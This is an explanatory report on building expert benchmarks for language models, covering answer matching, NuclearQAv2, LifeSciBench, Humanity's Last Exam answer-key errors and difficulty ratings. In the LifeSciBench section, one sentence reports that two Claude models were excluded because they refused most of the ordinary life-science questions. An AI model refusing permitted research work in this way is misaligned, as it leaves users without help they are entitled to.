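A simpler remedy is answer matching, which hides the options from the model but keeps the answer key. The model answers in free text, and a second language model decides whether the reply means the same as the reference answer. The second model only has to recognise a paraphrase, not solve the problem.

Chandak and colleagues first tested this on competition mathematics, where a program can check free-form answers exactly. They graded one model's answers in several ways and compared each verdict with the program's. They measured agreement with Scott's pi, a coefficient similar to Cohen's kappa.

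| Way of grading | Agreement with the true verdict |
|---|---|
| Answer matching | 0.97–0.98 |
| Language model as judge, without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| The tested model accepts or rejects each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| The option to which the tested model gives the highest probability | 0.07 |

Ordinary multiple choice mostly erred by giving credit for problems that the model could not solve in free text, which accounted for 85% of its wrong verdicts. Judging each option separately gave an overall accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its agreement was only 0.43 because it often gave credit for the wrong questions.

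The comparison with human grading used 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Answer matching again agreed best with the human grades. When recent models did the matching, they agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. Model judges without a reference answer agreed less well, and multiple choice agreed least.

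But the human graders were two of the study's authors, who lacked the expertise to judge most answers on their merits. They compared the answers with the reference instead, so they were doing answer matching themselves. The study shows that a language model can do this comparison in their place, but not whether a specialist would have accepted other answers or objected to the reasoning.

Answer matching also requires a question with one correct answer, or a key that lists every correct answer. "What is a good ALD process for MgF2?" has several, and a useful reply includes conditions and warnings that no key lists in full. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could get undeserved credit by being vague or naming several answers at once. For factual questions with a single answer, though, the method removes the options and costs about the same in total as multiple choice, or less,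 because models wrote longer replies to multiple-choice questions.

### NuclearQAv2: a benchmark without expert graders

*NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, dropped expert grading. The earlier Nuclear QA had 100 questions, and people sorted the answers into five grades from correct to nonsensical. The new benchmark has 1,239 questions: 750 boolean (true/false or yes/no), 206 numeric and 283 "verbal", which ask for a few words.

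All the questions draw on one textbook, *Introduction to Nuclear Engineering*. The numeric questions came from the book's exercises. Experts wrote some of the boolean questions, and Meta's Llama 3 70B wrote the rest, along with the verbal questions. People then removed the model-written questions that were incomplete or ambiguous.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The second column applies the correction for chance, which the paper doesn't use.

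| Model | Boolean | Boolean, corrected | Numeric | Verbal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.2 | 60.4 | 66.5 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.9 | 59.8 | 72.3 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 79.6 | 59.2 | 79.1 | 78.3 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 79.2 | 58.5 | 74.1 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.0 | 52.0 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o | 73.1 | 46.1 | 67.0 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.7 | 43.5 | 47.1 | 48.7 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 57.0 | 14.0 | 58.4 | 70.8 |
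| Mistral 7B | 38.3 | −23.4 | 3.1 | 51.6 |

Yuchi and colleagues write that most models do best on boolean questions and take this as a sign that factual recognition is comparatively easy. In their results, only three of the nine models score highest on boolean questions, one of them by half a point. After the correction for chance, every model scores lowest on the boolean format of the three. That doesn't prove the models are worst at facts, since each format has different questions. The four best models all score within a point of 80% on the boolean items, possibly because many of the answer keys for the items they missed are wrong or ambiguous. An expert could test this by checking the items that all four failed.

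Mistral's 38% is below the 50% expected from random guessing. The model may have added words that the exact-match program did not accept, or chosen one label too often. A person reading the replies would have seen within minutes which had happened.

Los Alamos gained a lot by giving up expert grading. The benchmark has twelve times as many questions as its predecessor, the team ran all nine models three times, and anyone can test another model without finding a nuclear engineer to grade it. The drawbacks are clearest in individual questions. One asks how much natural uranium it takes to make enriched fuel containing 1 kg of uranium-235. The answer key gives 200 kg, and the program accepts anything within 15%. But the amount depends on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste, which the question doesn't specify. For fuel enriched to 3%, the answer is about 183 kg if the waste contains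 0.2% uranium-235 and 219 kg if it contains 0.3%. The program would accept both, but it would reject the answer for 0.1%, which is about 158 kg. A good engineer would state the assumption, but the instructions require a number without any reasoning.

The verbal scores depend on an automated grader that nobody has compared with experts. Yuchi and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. Their published code specifies GPT-J-6B, a 2021 model, as the grader, and Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching became reliable only with recent models. The grader is given the reply and the reference answer but not the question. Its instructions also require a correct answer to share some wording with the reference. If the reference were "delayed neutrons", the wrong answer "prompt neutrons" would meet that condition.

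Most of this is not visible in the overall score, which weights each format by its number of questions. As a result, 61% of the score comes from the boolean items, where guessing helps most.

### What multiple choice does well

Multiple choice is still the right format for many purposes. Nananukul and Kejriwal spent $60.60 to run twelve models on 3,076 multiple-choice questions, which would buy about seven minutes of a cancer specialist's time at $500 an hour. The same answers also always receive the same marks, because a program scores them instead of human graders who might disagree.

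Whether multiple choice saves expert time depends on how many models are tested. Suppose experts need two hours to write and check a multiple-choice question with good wrong options, one hour to write an open question, and 15 minutes to grade an open answer. In 200 hours, they could make 100 multiple-choice questions, or write 160 open questions and grade one model's answers. If they had to grade twelve models, they would have time for only 50 open questions. The two formats take equal time per question at four models, and beyond that multiple choice covers more of the field in the same time.

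Coverage grows much further if a language model writes the questions. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team had a model write five questions about each of 885 astronomy review articles, for a total of 4,425, compared with 70 in ALDbench. In the published sample from the astronomy set, however, the correct option is the only one with two sentences, which is a familiar weakness.

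Inflated scores don't matter much if the models are still ranked correctly. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), accuracy on 850 paired items was 86.9% with answer options and about 70% to 71% without, and the ranking of the models was identical. But in the study by Chandak and colleagues, the rankings of several models changed significantly. Multiple choice is therefore safer for separating strong models from weak ones than for choosing between two similar ones.

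Experts can disagree about multiple-choice items too, but they do so before the test rather than after it. For another Argonne benchmark, AI4S, 140 researchers and other staff joined sessions to write and review questions on five sciences. When a question had more than one reviewer, they agreed on whether to accept it only 61% of the time. Cappello and colleagues cite an acceptance rate of about 25% as a sign of how hard the work is, but most of the 980 questions did not yet have a verdict. Reviewers had accepted 254 (80%) of the 317 that did.

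### Combining formats at Argonne

EAIRA is Argonne's scheme for deciding whether a model would make a good research assistant. It has four parts, each closer to real research than the last:

1. Multiple-choice questions test how much a model knows across a field. They include the astronomy and AI4S sets.
2. Open-response benchmarks test whether it can produce a useful answer. ALDbench belongs here, with its separate grades for relevance and specificity, and so does SciCode, in which programs test the code that models write for scientific problems.
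3. In "lab-style" experiments, an expert works through a research problem with several models and comments on every reply. The first three took about 20 hours of interaction and 100 prompts. In one, GPT-4o needed five prompts to reach the key idea of a recently published paper, while a version of OpenAI's later o1-preview needed one.
4. "Field-style" experiments record how many researchers use a model in their own work. At a session in November 2024, Argonne collected 180 conversations. About half the researchers compared the model to a PhD student or postdoc, but only 21% found its solutions notably novel.

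The first two parts are quick to repeat, at least where a program does the grading. The last two, lab-style and field-style experiments, can reveal failures that no set of single questions would, such as a model losing track of the problem after several exchanges. But lab-style experiments cover very few topics, and field-style ones produce more text than people can read. Argonne had Llama 3.3 70B score 125 of the conversations on 29 skills, and Cappello and colleagues caution that people still need to check those scores.

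The parts also test different subjects. The multiple-choice sets cover subjects such as astronomy and climate, the expert-graded questions cover thin films, and the first lab-style experiments dealt with parallel computing. If a model does well on the multiple-choice sets and badly on the expert-graded questions, the reason could be the format or the subject. A team with a single narrow subject can avoid this problem by asking some of the same questions in both formats.

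### Rules for choosing

- Use long free text and expert graders when several answers are acceptable, or when one wrong detail in a good answer could cost a user time or money. Budget for the grading of every model you expect to test, not just the first.
- Use short answers with a fixed key for facts and calculations that have one answer. State every assumption in the question, and have an expert check a sample of the automated verdicts, including some that the grader marked correct.
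- Use multiple choice to cover a wide field, to rerun a test on many models, or when the real task is itself a choice from a list. Run the items once with the question hidden and rewrite those that models solve by an obvious cue.
- Avoid true/false unless items are very cheap, and then report $2p - 1$ next to the raw score.
- If the budget allows two formats, write a few hundred keyed items for breadth and 50 to 100 open questions for depth. Put about 30 questions in both sets, worded so that they make sense without options, to measure how much the format alone changes the score.
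- Report each format separately, because an average depends mainly on how many questions of each kind the team happened to write.

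## Writing and checking the questions

Experts can grade an answer consistently only if they agree on what the question requires. Most of the work on an open-ended benchmark therefore comes before anyone tests a model. The team maps the field, recruits and instructs writers, collects their questions and reference answers, then reviews and revises them.

### From a map of the field to a finished question

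The map is a list of the field's subtopics and of the kinds of work its specialists do, with a rough number of questions for each. Without one, the questions reflect the interests of whoever writes them, as they did in ALDbench. For *LifeSciBench*, a benchmark of 750 tasks from biology and drug development, Liu, Ho and colleagues surveyed practising scientists about the work they do most often and grouped the replies into seven categories, such as analysing data, designing experiments and communicating findings. A map does not guarantee balance, though. The communication category ended up with nine tasks, too few for a reliable score of its own.

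The writers should come from different parts of the field, and preferably from different laboratories, because close colleagues share the same blind spots and shorthand. Some teams also test their writers. For *Xpertbench*, ByteDance's benchmark of professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and medicine, candidates had to pass an exam and write a trial task that a senior expert reviewed. Each expert could then submit at most three tasks, so that no one person's habits would dominate (*Xpertbench*, 2026). A narrow field may have too few experts for this limit. Six writers could write at most 18 questions under it, so a small team does better to limit the number of questions per topic.

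Writers need instructions on who is supposed to be asking and what a good question looks like. Without them, many specialists write the kind of exam questions they know from teaching. The ByteDance team trained its experts to distinguish exam questions from professional tasks, and had them describe the work situation, the background material and the required output. For short questions, it is usually enough to tell writers to ask one thing at a time, state the conditions that affect the answer, and include only what they could defend to a colleague.

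Writers then work alone and submit their questions before seeing anyone else's, because in a group session the first good question tends to set the pattern for the rest. If four of six writers independently ask about the same problem, it is probably central to the field. The team can merge the four questions and record the count.

Each writer adds a reference answer with sources straight away, before seeing any model's reply. This exposes questions that the writer can't answer and keeps a model's fluent reply from influencing the reference. If experts will grade with a criterion rubric, the writer also breaks the reference into separate criteria. Liu and colleagues required each criterion to cover a single concrete claim, calculation or decision that a grader could mark as met or not met from the response alone. "States that the air is younger than the ice" meets this requirement, unlike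 "explains the trapped air well".

Rubrics take a lot of time to write. In *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025), one rubric for summaries of legal cases took more than ten hours of expert effort. The same rubric applied to 100 cases, but a team that writes a new rubric for every question can't spread the work this way. The ByteDance team saved time by having a language model draft each rubric from the expert's reference answer, and experts then rewrote the draft. The risk is that experts will edit what the draft contains and miss points that the model left out.

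Review works best in two stages. First, a second specialist answers the question without seeing the reference answer, because a reviewer who reads the question and reference together is easily persuaded that the reference is right, especially outside their own speciality. If the two answers differ, the question may be ambiguous, the reference may be wrong, or the reviewer may have made a mistake, and a short conversation usually settles which. The reviewer then checks the reference and the rubric for errors and for points that the question does not require.

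The writer then revises the question, and the reviewer checks it again. After that, two experts can grade a few trial answers, which often reveals problems that the writer and reviewer missed. Sometimes the writer and reviewer cannot agree on a final version. The team should then drop the question, or treat it as contested if the disagreement is about the science.

### Beginners' questions and experts' probes

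ALDbench bases its questions on what a researcher or student new to a process might ask an AI assistant. Other benchmarks use questions that an expert thinks will expose shallow understanding. In ice-core research, a newcomer might ask, "How do scientists date an ice core?" A good answer mentions counting annual layers and several other methods. An expert who suspects that a model is only repeating textbook sentences might ask, "How precisely can you date the Vostok core by counting annual layers?" So little snow falls at Vostok that the layers are too thin and disturbed to count. A model that has only learned that ice cores have annual layers may well give a precision anyway.

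Questions from newcomers better show whether a student can rely on the model, while questions from experts, which few users will ever ask, reveal more about its understanding. A model could do well on one kind and badly on the other, and an average would hide this. The team should therefore label each question by its source and report the scores separately.

| Where the questions come from | What a high score suggests | What else could cause a low score |
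|---|---|---|
| What a newcomer would ask | The model gives beginners sound advice | Vague questions, since beginners often leave out conditions |
| What an expert thinks will expose shallow understanding | The model knows where the usual rules stop working | A concentration of rare exceptions, in a model that handles routine questions well |
| Tasks from a specialist's working day | The model could take over parts of the job | Trouble opening or reading the attached files |
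| Questions that earlier models failed | The model has overcome some of their weaknesses | Wrong or ambiguous reference answers |

### Rewriting a vague question

Suppose a glaciologist submits the question "How much colder was Vostok in the last ice age?" with the reference answer "about 8 °C". A colleague who hasn't seen that answer writes "about 12 °C". Both numbers are standard, but they describe different layers of air. On the Antarctic plateau, the air at the surface is usually colder than the air a few hundred metres up, where the snow forms. The hydrogen isotopes in the ice reflect the temperature of this upper layer, which changed by about 8 °C. Researchers traditionally multiplied this change by about 1.5 to get the change at the surface, or 12 °C.

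The writer tries again: "How much colder was the surface at Vostok in the coldest part of the last ice age than it is today?" This fixes the layer and the period. But another colleague now answers "perhaps 5 °C", because newer reconstructions, based on temperatures deep in the ice and on the properties of the old snow, give only about 4 to 7 °C for East Antarctica. The question has to name the method as well:

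"Researchers traditionally estimated past temperatures from the hydrogen isotopes in the Vostok ice core by using the relation between isotopes and temperature in present-day Antarctic snow. By that method, about how much colder than today was the coldest part of the last ice age (a) at the surface and (b) in the air layer where the snow forms? Why do the two figures differ?"

The reference answer now has three points:

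- At the surface: about 12 °C. Accept 10 to 14.
- In the layer where snow forms: about 8 °C. Accept 7 to 9.
- The surface is colder than the air above it, and the difference grows when the climate cools.

The two accepted ranges don't overlap, so a model that mixes up the layers gets no credit for the numbers. Two experts could disagree about the science and still give the same marks, because the question is about what a particular method yields.

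The model learns from the final version that there are two layers and that the method matters, so the question no longer tests whether it would notice this on its own. A real user would probably ask the first version. Liu and colleagues left their tasks somewhat open-ended for this reason, so that a model also has to judge how much detail to give. A team that wants to test this can keep the vague question and make the rubric precise instead. Either figure would then earn full marks if the answer states which temperature it refers to, and half marks if it doesn't.

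### Contested questions

The colleague who answered 5 °C understood the question. Specialists disagree about how cold the surface was because they disagree about whether today's relation between isotopes and temperature also held in the ice age. Rewording "How cold was it really?" will not give it a single reference answer. Fields such as cuprate superconductivity, the subject of the benchmark by Guo and colleagues, have many questions like this.

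When specialists disagree, a reference answer written by someone from one camp will probably contain that camp's view, and a model will lose marks for agreeing with the other. The question should therefore ask about the dispute: "What are the main estimates of how much colder the surface of East Antarctica was at the peak of the last ice age, and why do they differ?" A good answer gives both sets of estimates, the evidence for each and the assumption in dispute. An answer should lose marks for presenting one figure as settled. If most specialists now favour one side, the reference answer has to include that, and a model should lose marks for presenting the two sides as evenly matched. Someone from each camp should approve the reference answer, and it needs a date because the next drilling project may resolve the dispute.

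Contested questions also need a separate score, because they mainly measure whether a model knows the state of a debate. A model could do well on them and still make elementary mistakes about settled facts.

A task in LifeSciBench shows how a question that calls for judgement can end up with a one-sided rubric. The task describes experiments on an antibody against Alzheimer's disease, in mice that carry human immune cells in their brains. The model has to decide whether the results are enough to support the antibody, and to assess both the strength of the evidence and the main limitations of the mouse model. The rubric has eleven criteria worth 72 points. Five points are for concluding that the evidence is insufficient, and the other 67 are for limitations. It gives no points for evidence in the antibody's favour, such as the finding that it had the same effect as deleting the gene for its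 target, so an answer that weighed both sides would score no better than one that covered only the weaknesses.

### LifeSciBench

LifeSciBench is among the most thoroughly documented large-scale attempts to follow the whole procedure. OpenAI released it on 17 June 2026 with Tacit Labs, which coordinated the experts. The 173 writers all had a PhD and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. They wrote 750 tasks, more than half of which come with files such as microscope images, DNA sequences or spreadsheets. The rubrics contain 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task.

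Reviewers checked each task in four ways:

- The question asks for everything that the rubric rewards, and a grader can judge each criterion objectively.
- The task reflects real scientific work and takes several steps of reasoning, so that looking up a fact is not enough.
- The evidence supplied, accepted science or expert judgement supports every claim in the rubric.
- Spelling and formatting don't get in the way.

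Every accepted task went through at least two rounds of expert review and an average of six rounds of automated checks. It also needed either a verifiable answer or at least 90% agreement among experts in the area. Liu and colleagues do not state how many experts judged each task. If there were fewer than ten, all of them had to agree to reach 90%. The rule makes grading more reliable but tends to exclude questions that experts still dispute.

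Another 453 experts, none of whom had written tasks, then rated the finished benchmark. At least 96% agreed with each of four favourable statements, for example that a task reflected realistic work. The preprint reports that 86.8% strongly agreed with that statement, while OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) gives 90.4%. The experts judged whether the tasks looked realistic, well grounded and useful, but Liu and colleagues don't describe any check in which experts solved the tasks without the rubric and compared the results. That would be a much harder test of the reference answers.

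One of the published examples contains a fault that the first of the four checks should have caught. The model receives measurements of gene activity across a slice of a cervical tumour and has to recommend the "1–2 most promising targeted therapies". But the rubric gives points for identifying five different target proteins, and 3 points for a remark about checkpoint inhibitors, a type of drug that the question doesn't mention. The printed version leaves out some criteria for four of the proteins. If those criteria are worth 6 points per protein, as they are for the fifth, the full rubric adds up to 100 points. An answer that followed the instruction, discussed only the two proteins worth the most points and got everything about them right would score 70, which is exactly the pass mark, so a single mistake would fail it. An answer that ignored the instruction and covered all five proteins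 could contain several mistakes and still pass.

OpenAI tested five models and let them search the internet freely. An automated grader applied the rubrics. The score is the average share of points earned, and the pass rate is the share of tasks on which a response earned at least 70% of the points.

| Model | Developer | Mean score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI | 57.6% | 36.1% |
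| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 47.9% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 39.9% | 13.0% |

GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks but 28.1% of those with files or links. On 109 tasks, it usually earned at least half of the points but passed less than a fifth of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model often gets partway and then misses a constraint or uses the wrong evidence. Grading requirements that the question never mentions would produce the same pattern, so someone would have to read the failed answers to find out how much each cause contributes.

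OpenAI has a clear interest in these results. It says it designed LifeSciBench to measure and continuously improve the real-world impact of GPT-Rosalind, its life-sciences model, and its product page, *Rosalind*, cites a LifeSciBench result as a selling point. Nothing suggests that OpenAI trained the model on the tasks themselves, but a company that decides what good life-science work looks like, builds a test around it and improves its model with that test in mind will probably do better on it than a competitor with other priorities. The near tie between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro suggests that the benchmark does not strongly favour OpenAI's general models. It is harder to interpret why GPT-Rosalind's pass rate is 10 points higher than that of GPT-5.5, the model from which OpenAI trained it.

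Liu and colleagues acknowledge the conflict of interest and note that licensing, privacy and biological safety may limit the release of the tasks. Giving an outside tester access to the tasks would help. For GeneBench-Pro, a related test of data analysis in genetics, OpenAI promised 50 questions to the independent firm Artificial Analysis. GeneBench-Pro also avoids rubrics, because OpenAI generates the data itself and a program can compare each result with a known answer.

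Later scores are difficult to compare with those from June. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 60.3% for the new model and 59.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, without stating whether these were mean scores or pass rates. As mean scores, they would be slightly above GPT-Rosalind's 57.6%, but as pass rates they would be a very large improvement. The test appears in a footnote as "LifeSciBench Gold v1", so the set of tasks may have changed too. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 were left out because they refused most of the questions, so the comparison is only between two OpenAI models on an OpenAI benchmark. The newer model scored 0.4 points higher on this benchmark, but improved from 22.4% to 64.6% on a test of scientific computing in the same announcement. If the LifeSciBench figures are mean scores, one possible reason for the small gain is that some of the remaining points are for things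 that a good answer has no reason to include.

### Selecting questions that models fail

Many teams test their questions on current models and keep the ones that the models get wrong. This saves experts from grading hundreds of nearly perfect answers and leaves room for later models to score higher. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known example, with 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Contributors first put each question to several leading models, and it went to human reviewers only if the models failed. According to the University of Sydney (2026), nearly 1,000 experts took part, and the questions included one about translating an inscription on a Roman tombstone and one about the tendons attached to a small bone in hummingbirds.

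The trouble is that a model also "fails" a question if the reference answer is wrong. Let $f$ be the share of submitted questions with a wrong or ambiguous reference, $r$ the probability that the models fail such a question, and $q$ the probability that they fail a sound one. The share of bad questions among those that survive the selection is

$$f' = \frac{f\,r}{f\,r + (1-f)\,q}$$

Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them bad, and only the questions that models fail are kept. If the models fail 95% of the bad questions and 20% of the sound ones, about 48 bad and 190 sound questions remain, which raises the share of bad questions from 5% to 20%. If better models still fail 95% of the bad questions but only 5% of the sound ones, the share rises to 50%. As models improve, this selection increasingly favors questions with mistakes in the answer key.

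In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Using human review and AI analysis, it estimated that published research directly contradicted the reference answers to 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse blamed the way the benchmark rewarded contributors, and released a smaller set of vetted questions.

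One notorious question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer is oganesson. Researchers in Russia first made it that year, producing at most a few atoms that each lasted about a millisecond, so for practically the whole year there was none on Earth. Chemists also expect that it would be a solid at room temperature. A chemist would sensibly answer radon. On the forum Hacker News, in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, Metacelsus complained that the writers had aimed for "gotchas" instead of deep questions. Selecting questions that models fail encourages this even among honest writers, because a trick defeats a model more easily than a subtle point of science does.

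The organisers responded by running their own check and revising their paper. Experts disagreed with the reference answers to about 18% of the questions in this part of the benchmark. When a single dissenting expert was enough to count against a question, the figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's 29%. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the rule for counting a question as wrong. Neither number is an exact error rate, because contradicting papers and dissenting experts can also be mistaken. But even if only 18% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that always answered correctly would score only about 82% on these questions. By September 2026, the best score on the whole benchmark in OpenAI's comparison was 65.0%, by Claude Fable 5.1 with tools. Scores are now high enough that faulty reference answers make small differences between models unreliable.

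Selecting questions that certain models fail also makes those models' scores look worse than they should. If a model gets a question right in half of its attempts but happens to fail when the writer tries it, the question goes into the benchmark. On the next run, the same model will get about half of such questions right and appear to have improved. Comparing it with a model that wasn't used for selection is unfair, because the questions weren't chosen for the other model's failures.

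Selecting tasks that models fail can also conflict with realism. The ByteDance team looked for tasks that current models usually fail, but also required them to be typical and common in the profession. As models improve at everyday work, fewer tasks meet both conditions, and a team that insists on failure will end up with unusual ones. Ruan and colleagues instead judged difficulty by features of the material. For legal cases, they worked with legal researchers to identify what makes a case hard to summarise, such as the length of the documents and the number of appeals. These features don't depend on whether the reference answer is correct, so this method doesn't concentrate errors the way selecting for model failure does.

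A team that still wants to select against models can limit the damage:

- Finish the expert review first, and run the models afterwards.
- Have a fresh specialist answer every question that all the models failed, without seeing the reference. In LifeSciBench, the obvious place to start would be the 171 tasks that no model ever passed.
- Look at the wrong answers. If several models from different companies give the same one, the reference may be at fault.
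- Keep a random sample of the questions that the models got right. If the models failed 40 of 200 questions, the team could keep those 40 and 20 of the other 160, and count each of the 20 eight times. The weighted score then estimates performance on all 200.
- Name the models used for the selection, and leave them out of the ranking.

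## Rating the difficulty of the questions

A score of 60% means little unless the reader knows how hard the questions were. Difficulty ratings also help the organisers see whether they have too many easy questions, and whether a model fails mainly on the hard ones. One expert can label each question, or a panel can rate it on a scale. The organisers can also compare how experts and skilled outsiders answer it, or count how often test-takers fail it. Labels and ratings take less work, but they are opinions, and they often don't match how well people and models do on the questions.

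### Labels and panel ratings

The quickest method is for the writer to mark each question as easy, medium or hard. However, this records only one person's view, and that person already knows the answer. Writers also have different standards. A glaciologist who teaches first-year students may call a question hard when a colleague who drills ice cores every summer calls it routine.

With a panel, several experts rate every question independently on a scale with a written description of each level, and the organisers average the ratings. Averaging cancels out some of the raters' individual quirks. If single ratings have reliability $r$ (0 for pure noise, 1 for no noise), the Spearman–Brown formula from test theory gives the reliability of an average of $n$ raters:

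$$R = \frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians rated the difficulty of exam-style questions, and their agreement coefficient was only 0.21. At that level of agreement, the average of ten raters' scores has a reliability of 0.73, which is usable, but the average of two raters' scores has a reliability of only 0.35.

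Small panels also leave wide margins of error. If seven experts' ratings of a question have a standard deviation of 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, the 95% interval around their average is about ±1.1. The organisers can't say from this that a question with an average of 3.3 is harder than one with 2.7. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that the raters share. If all seven miss the same trap in a question, their average difficulty rating will be too low.

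### How well teachers predict difficulty

Exams allow a direct check on difficulty ratings because many students answer the same questions. In *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty*, Zotos, de Jong and colleagues (2025) asked three professors to estimate what percentage of students had correctly answered each of 112 true/false questions from two machine learning courses. The professors were qualified to teach the courses but had never done so. The rank correlation between their estimates and the actual results (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) ranged from about 0 to 0.24, and averaging the three professors' estimates did not help. Their estimates correlated moderately with one another, so the professors partly agreed on which questions should be hard.

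Teaching assistants in physics did little better in *Exploring one aspect of pedagogical content knowledge of teaching assistants* (2020). They overestimated students' results on a standard test of electricity and magnetism by 15% on average, and the largest errors were on some of the hardest questions. Their average prediction was between 45% and 65% for all but five questions, which would make nearly every question medium in difficulty.

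Experts agreed much better in *Analysis of Learner Independent Variables for Estimating Assessment Items Difficulty Level* (2022), where they sorted the questions from three courses into low, moderate and high difficulty and their judgements correlated at 0.81 to 0.86. They had a detailed written explanation of the three levels, and a course has a syllabus that defines what students should know. A research field has no syllabus, so its experts will probably agree less even with good instructions. Agreement between experts also doesn't establish that their ratings are accurate, since the Groningen professors partly agreed with each other and were still wrong about the students.

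A language model can provide an extra difficulty rating. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026), twelve models rated questions from two medical licensing exams. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked the questions most accurately, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.49 with the real results. But it placed the average question at about the 20th to 25th percentile of difficulty, when the true average is near the 50th. Such a rating could help find questions that the panel has misjudged, but it is a poor guide to how hard the whole set is.

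### Why experts disagree

Much of the wide spread of ratings in ALDbench probably comes from how narrow specialisms within a field are. One of the Groningen professors declined to rate 22 of the 112 questions for lack of specific knowledge, although all of them came from that professor's broad subject. Organisers should let raters skip such questions, because a rater who has to guess at the difficulty will probably choose the middle of the scale, which makes the average look more certain than it is.

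Experts also use "hard" for two different things. Consider these questions about Vostok:

- At what depth did drillers reach the lake beneath the ice?
- Why does the age difference between ice and air grow in cold periods?

The answer to the depth question is about 3,769 metres, and a glaciologist who has not memorised it can't work it out. The question about cold periods needs several steps of reasoning, but each step uses knowledge that every ice-core specialist has. One rater may call the depth question hard because few people know the number, while another may call it easy because it requires no reasoning.

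Xiong and colleagues found the same distinction in medical exams. They gave Claude Opus 5 several hundred questions with their real difficulty and asked it to describe what the hard ones had in common. One pattern was that hard questions depended on a rare fact that the examinee could not derive. In one example, a woman with a long medical history asks for a copper contraceptive coil, and the examinee has to pick the condition that rules it out. The answer is Wilson disease, which causes copper to build up in the body. The length of the question and the number of options did not seem to matter much. These patterns are hypotheses, and giving the descriptions to models did not consistently improve their difficulty ratings.

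Hindsight also distorts ratings, because people who have read an answer find it hard to imagine not knowing it. The Groningen professors, who had the answers in front of them, seldom predicted a success rate below 50%, although fewer than 40% of students answered some of the questions correctly. Hindsight is only one possible explanation, since Zotos and colleagues did not test professors without the answers. An easy safeguard is for the specialist who answers each new question without the reference answer to rate its difficulty before seeing the reference.

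### GPQA: comparing experts with outsiders

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), which David Rein and seven colleagues released in 2023, replaced opinions about difficulty with a comparison of test results. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 four-option questions. Other specialists in the same subject then answered them, as did skilled people from outside it, who could search the web freely and spent over 30 minutes per question on average. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the specialists got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later recognised, and the outsiders got 34%. Correcting for guessing lowers the specialists' 65% to 53% and the outsiders' 34% to 12%, so half an hour of searching helped the outsiders very little.

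The best-known part of GPQA is Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a question qualified if the experts answered it correctly and at most one of three outsiders did. This rule removes many questions that are hard only because they are ambiguous or have a wrong reference answer, since two independent experts would rarely arrive at the same wrong answer. It removes easy questions much less reliably. If half of all skilled outsiders could answer a question, there is still a 50% chance that at most one of three will get it right.

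The gap also doesn't show why outsiders fail. An obscure fact that isn't on the web produces the same gap as a problem that takes years of training to understand. The method is also labour-intensive. Three outsiders spending half an hour on each of 448 questions adds up to 672 hours. For 70 open-ended questions it would be 105 hours, and experts would then have to grade the outsiders' answers. Organisers who repeated the procedure today would have to keep the outsiders from using AI, or they would be measuring the AI's knowledge.

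In late 2023, the best model scored 39%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that leading models passed the experts' range within roughly a year. By September 2026 the top score in Vals AI's tests was 95.45%, and the company had stopped running Diamond on new models because it was saturated. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. It prints the experts' 65% next to the Diamond scores, but that is their score on all 448 questions. The experts must have done considerably better on Diamond, because the selection kept questions they had answered correctly.

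The questions are as hard for people outside the field as they were in 2023, but for leading models they have gone from very hard to easy in less than three years. The gap between experts and outsiders therefore no longer indicates how hard the questions are for a model.

### Failure rates

The most direct way to measure a question's difficulty for models is to count how often they fail it. If experts give marks from 1 to 5, the organisers first decide which marks count as a failure, preferably before anyone sees the results. The count requires no extra grading once the experts have marked the answers, but it comes too late to help choose the questions.

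The measure is coarse when there are few models. If five models each answer a question once, its failure rate can take only six values, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. Questions that every model fails can't be ranked against each other, and LifeSciBench has many of them.

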